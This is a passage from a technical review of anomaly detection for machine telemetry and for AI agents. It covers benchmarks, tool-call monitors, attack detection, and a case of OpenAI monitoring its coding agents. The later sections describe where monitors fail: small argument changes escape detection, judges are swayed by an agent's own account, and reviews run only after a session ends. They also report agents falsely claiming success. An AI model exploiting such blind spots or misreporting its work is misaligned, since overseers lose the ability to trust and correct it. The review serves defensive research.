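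For the company with 1,000 metrics, the benefit depends on how well the model recognizes false alarms. The next table compares four cases, using Gemini 4's price per call. "90% accurate" means the model keeps 90% of true alarms and rejects 90% of false ones. The third row uses GPT-5's error rates from ARFBench, where it missed 12% of anomalous graphs and flagged 53% of normal ones. The sensitive detector catches 98% of anomalous windows but flags 5% of normal ones.

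| Arrangement | Cost a day | True alarms (of 288) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap detector alone | – | 259 | 2,877 | 8% |
| Cheap detector, then a 90% accurate model | $28 | 233 | 288 | 45% |
| Cheap detector, then GPT-5's error rates | $28 | 229 | 1,523 | 13% |
| Sensitive detector, then a 90% accurate model | $132 | 254 | 1,439 | 15% |

Sorting is affordable in every case, but only the setup in the second row comes close to being a usable monitor. The ARFBench false alarm rate was measured on only 17 normal graphs. However, engineers had already found those graphs suspicious, so they resemble the windows a cheap detector would pass to a language model.

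A combined system may raise few false alarms for reasons other than its language model. In *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026), a system for industrial equipment raised no false alarms in a run where an isolation forest raised 273. The system used its language model mainly to confirm alarms. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini gave nearly identical results, which suggests that other parts of the system accounted for much of its performance. Results can also depend on the prompt. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026), a paper on software vulnerabilities, describes the decisions of a language model used to confirm alarms as highly sensitive to the prompt's wording and to how much material the model receives at once.

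A language model in the second stage cannot recover anomalies that the first detector missed. If the detector catches 90% of anomalies and the model keeps 90% of those, the system catches 81%. The loss is worse when the detector misses an entire type of fault. A detector that flags only large jumps will never send the model a frozen sensor or a slow drift, even if the model could recognize them.

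Checking a random sample of the unflagged windows would catch few of the missed anomalies. In the example, the cheap detector leaves about 285,000 windows unflagged each day, and 29 of them are anomalous. Checking a 1% sample with Gemini 4 would cost about $26 a day, and the sample would contain a missed anomaly only about once every three and a half days. The money would probably be better spent on a second cheap detector that detects different faults.

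## Monitoring AI systems with language models

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, and it leaves records much as other programs do. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of these records. Nine detect anomalies in an agent's behaviour, and another 16 try to identify the agent or step responsible for a failed run.

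### Numbers, tool calls and text

An agent's records contain numbers, structured entries and text, and evidence from machine telemetry applies better to some of these than to others.

The numbers include latency, token counts, error rates and, during training, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. These are ordinary time series, so the findings for pumps and servers should apply almost unchanged. A fixed threshold catches a sudden jump in the loss with very little computation. A language model given the same values as digits would still have trouble with long windows and with contextual anomalies, such as a loss that levels off too early.

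Most of the structured entries are tool calls, which record the tool's name, arguments and response. The name is like a log template, and the arguments are like the variable parts that log parsing discards, so a detector that keeps only the names would probably miss a familiar call with a wrong argument. A newly added tool is like a new log template, which detectors trained on older logs handle badly.

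Language models can use the wording of log messages to detect anomalies, and they should be able to do the same with an AI agent's messages and written reasoning. However, an ordinary log message appears because a program reached a particular line of code. A language model generates the agent's messages, so the agent may write "the refund is complete" whether or not the refund went through.

### Unusual runs and known faults

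A monitor can look for departures from normal behaviour or for a kind of bad behaviour that someone has described in advance. Looking for departures requires only records of normal runs and can catch faults that nobody has thought of. But it can also flag harmless behaviour, such as the first payment to a new supplier, which is usually legitimate. It can also miss a fault that occurs in most runs, because that fault looks normal.

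A monitor for known faults needs examples or a description of each one. It can identify the type of fault it has found, but it may miss faults of other types. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) applies the same distinction to finding the faulty step, and criticizes an earlier method, OAT, for learning only from successful runs, which leaves it with no information about what failure looks like.

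### One run through a monitor

Suppose an agent has to pay the July invoice from a supplier called Nordfelt Tools. The monitor records six steps:

| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the invoice | $1,200 owed to Nordfelt Tools |
| 2 | Looks up the supplier | Nordfelt Tools, account 4471; Nordfelt Travel, account 4417 |
| 3 | Writes in its reasoning that the account is 4417 | – |
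| 4 | Checks the budget | Approved |
| 5 | Pays $1,200 to account 4417 | Paid |
| 6 | Reports that the invoice is paid | – |

The monitor first checks the numbers. The run took 4.5 seconds and 2,290 tokens, both within the range of past runs. It then checks the order of the tool calls, which is also normal. Finally, it compares their contents. In past runs, the account in the payment always belonged to the supplier on the invoice. In this run it doesn't, so the monitor raises an alarm at step 5.

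Account 4417 is a contextual anomaly because it exists and is wrong only for this payment. The alarm points to step 5, although the mistake began at step 3. A monitor that read only the final message would find nothing wrong. The monitor could stop the payment if it ran before each tool call, but could only report it if it ran at the end of the session.

### Detection from the numbers alone

In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether simple measurements are enough to detect such failures. They recorded runs of two multi-agent systems, one for stock-market questions and one for research and writing. They reduced each run to 16 features, such as token counts, latency and the number of steps, and ran classical anomaly detectors on these features.

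XGBoost, trained on labelled runs, was 98% accurate on the stock-market system and 95% on the writing system. SVDD, which learns a boundary around normal runs and flags anything outside it, reached 96% and 90%. The published scores imply the following false alarms:

| Detector | Stock market (271 normal runs) | Writing (49 normal runs) |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1 (0.4%) | 6 (12%) |
| SVDD | 9 (3%) | 12 (24%) |

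The runs came from real agents answering prepared prompts, but the labels made the anomalies easy to detect. Pathak and colleagues counted a run as anomalous if it called any agent or tool more than once. The features include the total number of steps and the number of different steps, so a detector can almost recompute this label. The rule is also too strict for many agents, which may have good reason to use a search tool twice. Most of the anomalies that both detectors missed were runs that took a short wrong path without repeating a step or causing an error.

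Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used a label that doesn't depend on the run's structure. Their agent, based on Llama 3.1 8B, handled airline and retail requests from simulated customers, and a run succeeded only if the database ended in the correct state. The number of steps detected failures with an AUROC of 0.72, and transcript length with an AUROC of 0.64. Transcript length was useful only for airline requests, as failed retail runs were slightly shorter than successful ones.

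A better signal came from inside the model. At each step, the agent's network computes a list h of d numbers before it acts. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far this list lies from its average over successful runs:

z = ‖(h − μ) / σ‖ / √d

Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the numbers over successful runs. If every number is two standard deviations from its mean, z is 2. A run's anomaly score is its highest z. This score had an AUROC of 0.79, but only 0.62 on failures in which the tools reported no errors. The method also requires access to the model's internal values, which customers of a commercial model rarely have.

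The researchers also asked Mistral 24B whether each run had failed, and it answered "yes" for 99% of them. About 90% of the runs had failed, so answering "yes" almost every time would give a high F1. When they used the probability Mistral gave to its answer as a score, the AUROC was 0.43, no better than guessing.

### TrajAD: a model trained to check each step

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a language model to decide whether a run is anomalous and to name the first faulty step. They started with successful runs from AgentBank, a public collection covering reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and tasks in simulated physical environments. They then changed one step in each run and had another language model write the rest. The changes introduced three kinds of fault:

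- a failed task, caused by faulty reasoning or a wrong tool call
- wasted effort, such as a loop that doesn't affect the result
- continuing when the task was impossible or already finished

This produced 63,484 runs, half of them normal. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 90% of the data and tested it on the rest, alongside general models that received only a prompt. On this balanced test, flagging every run would give a macro-F1 of 33%.

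| Model | Macro-F1 | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|
| TrajAD (Qwen3 4B, trained) | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, prompted | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3 Mini, prompted | 30.7% | 3.3% |

Training made models moderately better at detecting errors and much better at finding the faulty step. A model got credit for finding the step only if it gave the exact step number and described the error in words similar to the reference. Liu and colleagues required the description because models could score about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often by guessing. But the descriptions are compared by their characters, so a prompted model that described the right error in its own words might get no credit, while TrajAD had learned the expected wording in training.

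The comparison also includes no prompted model with more than 8 billion parameters. It therefore supports training a small model over prompting one of similar size, but it doesn't show how TrajAD compares with the strongest general models of 2026.

The study does not report a false-alarm rate. With half the runs anomalous, TrajAD's precision of 82.9% and recall of 82.5% would correspond to false alarms on about 17% of normal runs. This estimate is rough because the published scores appear to be averages over tasks.

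All the faults are artificial. Reviewers checked 500 runs and agreed with the labeled fault type in 96.2% of cases and the labeled location in 94.5%, so the labels are mostly sound. A more serious problem is that another language model wrote the end of every anomalous run but not of the normal ones, so TrajAD may have learned to recognize the change in writing style as well as the fault.

TrajAD was trained without the simulated physical tasks and then tested on them. Its macro-F1 was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% it reached after training on all the tasks, but it found the faulty step in 38.3% of cases instead of 52.5%. This test doesn't show whether TrajAD relies on knowledge of how agents fail or on a clue in the writing style, because either could carry over to new tasks.

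### TraceAegis: learning the normal use of tools

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, learn from normal runs instead of from examples of faults. Their detector needs only the tool calls and responses, which a company can record at the gateway between an agent and its tools. One of their test agents reads a patient's symptoms, asks a tool for suitable clinic departments and fetches the checklist for each department. TraceAegis works in four steps:

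1. A program arranges the tools in levels according to their order in past runs. Tools that appear in either order, such as the checklists for two departments, share a level.
2. The program splits each run into short sequences that pass through the levels, such as the calls that lead from a symptom to one department.
3. A language model summarizes the conditions under which each sequence occurs. For example, knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
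4. For a new run, the program checks whether each sequence has occurred before. A language model then checks whether its conditions hold.

The fourth step can catch a contextual anomaly, such as sending a patient with back pain to the psychiatry department. The invented payment to the wrong supplier is also a contextual anomaly.

The second test agent submits purchase requests to the right division of a simulated car manufacturer. Each agent had 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. The published scores imply that each test used 300 of the normal runs. The table shows how many of the 300 abnormal runs each method caught and how many of the 300 normal runs it wrongly flagged.

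| Model and method | Clinic: caught | Clinic: false alarms | Purchasing: caught | Purchasing: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 233 | 15 | 227 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with TraceAegis | 289 | 10 | 280 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, prompted | 233 | 6 | 147 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B with TraceAegis | 291 | 23 | 280 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 27B, prompted | 228 | 157 | 104 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B with TraceAegis | 280 | 108 | 214 | 65 |

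TraceAegis raised false alarms on 3% to 8% of normal runs with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. With Gemma, it raised them on 36% of normal clinic runs and 22% of normal purchasing runs, so its false alarm rate depends on the model.

TraceAegis improved detection most when the order of the tools was normal but the content was wrong. In the purchasing test, 150 such runs sent a request to the wrong division, such as a request for a service sent to the equipment division. Prompted GPT-OSS caught only 13 of them, while GPT-OSS with TraceAegis caught 130. A general model may lack information about how a particular company divides its work, but past runs contain it.

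Splitting the runs into short sequences was essential. Without it, GPT-OSS's accuracy on the clinic runs fell from 95% to 42%, which is worse than random guessing. Longer sequences mixed visits to several departments, and the resulting rules left out some symptoms.

Both benchmark agents follow fixed, simulated workflows, so their normal behaviour is unusually regular. An agent that writes software or does research may take a different path each time, and this kind of detector would then flag many harmless runs. Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's own agent, where it caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that an internal testing team had created. They don't report how many of that agent's normal runs it flagged.

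### What the tool calls contain

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared several ways of detecting sessions in which an attacker had altered the arguments or responses of tool calls. The detectors were trained on sessions labelled as normal or attacked, so they learned to recognize known kinds of attack.

Zavrak tested two sets of features, metadata and content. The metadata were the tool's name, a number computed from the arguments and the length of the response. The content features came from a small language model that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Some detectors treated a session as a graph, linking successive calls and calls that shared data. Others ignored these links and averaged the features over the session.

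The table shows results on RAS-Eval, a benchmark of calendar, file, database and web tasks. The training data did not include the test tasks.

| Features and detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata, graph network | 0.640 | – | – |
| Content, graph network | 0.917 | 77% | 11% |
| Content, logistic regression | 0.917 | 87% | 13% |
| Content, random forest | 0.974 | 97% | 19% |
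| Content, XGBoost | 0.975 | 93% | 7% |

Content mattered far more than the choice of detector, and the graph added little. Metadata leaves out the same kind of evidence as log templates do. The best detectors here were classical and used a language model only to represent the text.

Results also depended heavily on how the data was split. A different graph network using metadata had an AUROC of 0.90 when sessions from the same task could appear in both training and test data, but 0.64 when the tasks were separate, because it had learned which tools belong to which task. With content features, the AUROC fell less, from 0.99 to 0.89. Random splits had similarly inflated results on server logs.

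Attacks that made small changes were hard to detect. In one test, the graph network caught 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and responses but only 37% of those that changed arguments alone. The second figure is imprecise because it is based on only 57 attacks.

On ATBench, a collection of shorter sessions with subtler attacks, the classical detectors did much worse. They caught 60% to 65% of attacks and raised false alarms on 21% to 31% of normal sessions.

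Both datasets are research benchmarks and contain far more attacks than ordinary traffic would. In RAS-Eval, 86% of the sessions are attacks, so flagging every session would give an F1 of about 0.93. The attacks all targeted one model, GLM-4-Flash, while the normal sessions came from eight. Zavrak found that metadata didn't reveal which model had produced a session, but acknowledges that the content might. The high AUROC could therefore come partly from recognizing GLM-4-Flash's writing.

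### When an agent wrongly reports success

Altered tool calls leave something unusual in the record, but an agent that stops early and reports that it has finished may not. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs from seven agent frameworks on security-focused tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, which standard checks had missed.

Prompted language models have been poor at recognizing when an AI agent falsely reports success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five models with five kinds of prompt on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The best model at separating false reports of success from true ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an AUROC of only 0.640. Giving it the full specification of the task lowered its score to 0.632, so missing information was not the main problem.

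The models also rated failed runs as more likely to be failures when the agent admitted failure than when it wrongly reported success, which suggests that the agent's account influenced their judgement. On AppWorld, where agents write no closing message, GPT-4o still scored at most 0.537, while a trained detector reached 0.953. Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason to check the state of the database or files rather than rely on a model's reading of the transcript.

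### Finding the step that caused a failure

Wang (2026) compared GPT-4 with AgentTrace, a method that uses no language model. AgentTrace turns a failed run into a graph whose nodes are the agents' actions. It links successive actions by one agent, messages between agents, and actions that produce data with actions that use it. It then works backwards from the step where the error appeared and ranks the earlier steps, mainly by their position in the run and their links to other steps.

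On 550 failed runs of 8 to 15 steps, AgentTrace ranked the true cause first in 94.9% of cases and took 0.12 seconds per run. GPT-4 identified the right step in 68.5% of cases and took 8.3 seconds. This was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

In 82 of its 173 wrong answers, GPT-4 named the step where the failure became visible, even though the prompt had identified that step and asked for the earliest cause. This is the same mistake as blaming a slow disk when a network card has failed. In one example, GPT-4 blamed step 5, where the program crashed, although a coding agent had written a faulty comparison at step 3 and a reviewing agent had then approved it.

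The AgentTrace result depends heavily on how Wang generated the data. All 550 runs are synthetic, each has a single inserted fault, and 60% of the faults are at step 2 or 3. AgentTrace found the cause in 87.3% of cases using only features that describe a step's position. Wang argues that early mistakes also matter most in real systems, because later steps build on them. That may be true, but showing it would require testing the method on real failures.

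Naagarajan and Streif found the opposite pattern in their customer-service runs. On three sets of failures, always picking the last step matched the label in 67%, 88% and 96% of cases. GPT-4o did worse on all three because it tended to choose an earlier step. Most of these agents had given up, and by convention the label marks the point where they gave up.

The researchers replayed the runs to find out how often a failure has a decisive step. After each action, they checked whether the correct remaining actions could still complete the task. Some action made success impossible in only 66 of the 596 failures. In those 66, always naming the last step was about as good as guessing. A score for locating faults therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores of such position-based rules.

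Newer models beat such rules on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, but they are still often wrong. *FALAT* (2026) reports how often Claude Sonnet 4 and the paper's own search method name the exact step. The last column gives the result for the best simple position rule from Naagarajan and Streif.

| Who&When runs | Claude Sonnet 4 | FALAT | Position rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams assembled by an algorithm | 38.8% | 46.0% | 16% |
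| Teams designed by hand | 18.9% | 29.1% | 12% |

### What developers monitor

AI companies already use language models to monitor their own agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI built with GPT-5.4 Thinking. After a coding agent's session ends, the model reviews the agent's tool calls and internal reasoning for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with company rules, and sends suspicious cases to people. Because the review happens after the session, it can't prevent the actions it flags.

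OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures by a model trained to work on long tasks. Limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi welcomes the pause but warns against repeatedly patching the latest problem.

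Few published methods can analyze an agent's work while it is still running. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, four of the nine studies on detecting anomalies support analysis during a run, and none of the 16 on diagnosing failures do. They also found that even detailed logs can omit evidence a monitor needs, including messages between agents and an agent's permissions. Without a record of those permissions, a monitor can flag a payment as unusual but can't establish that it was unauthorized.
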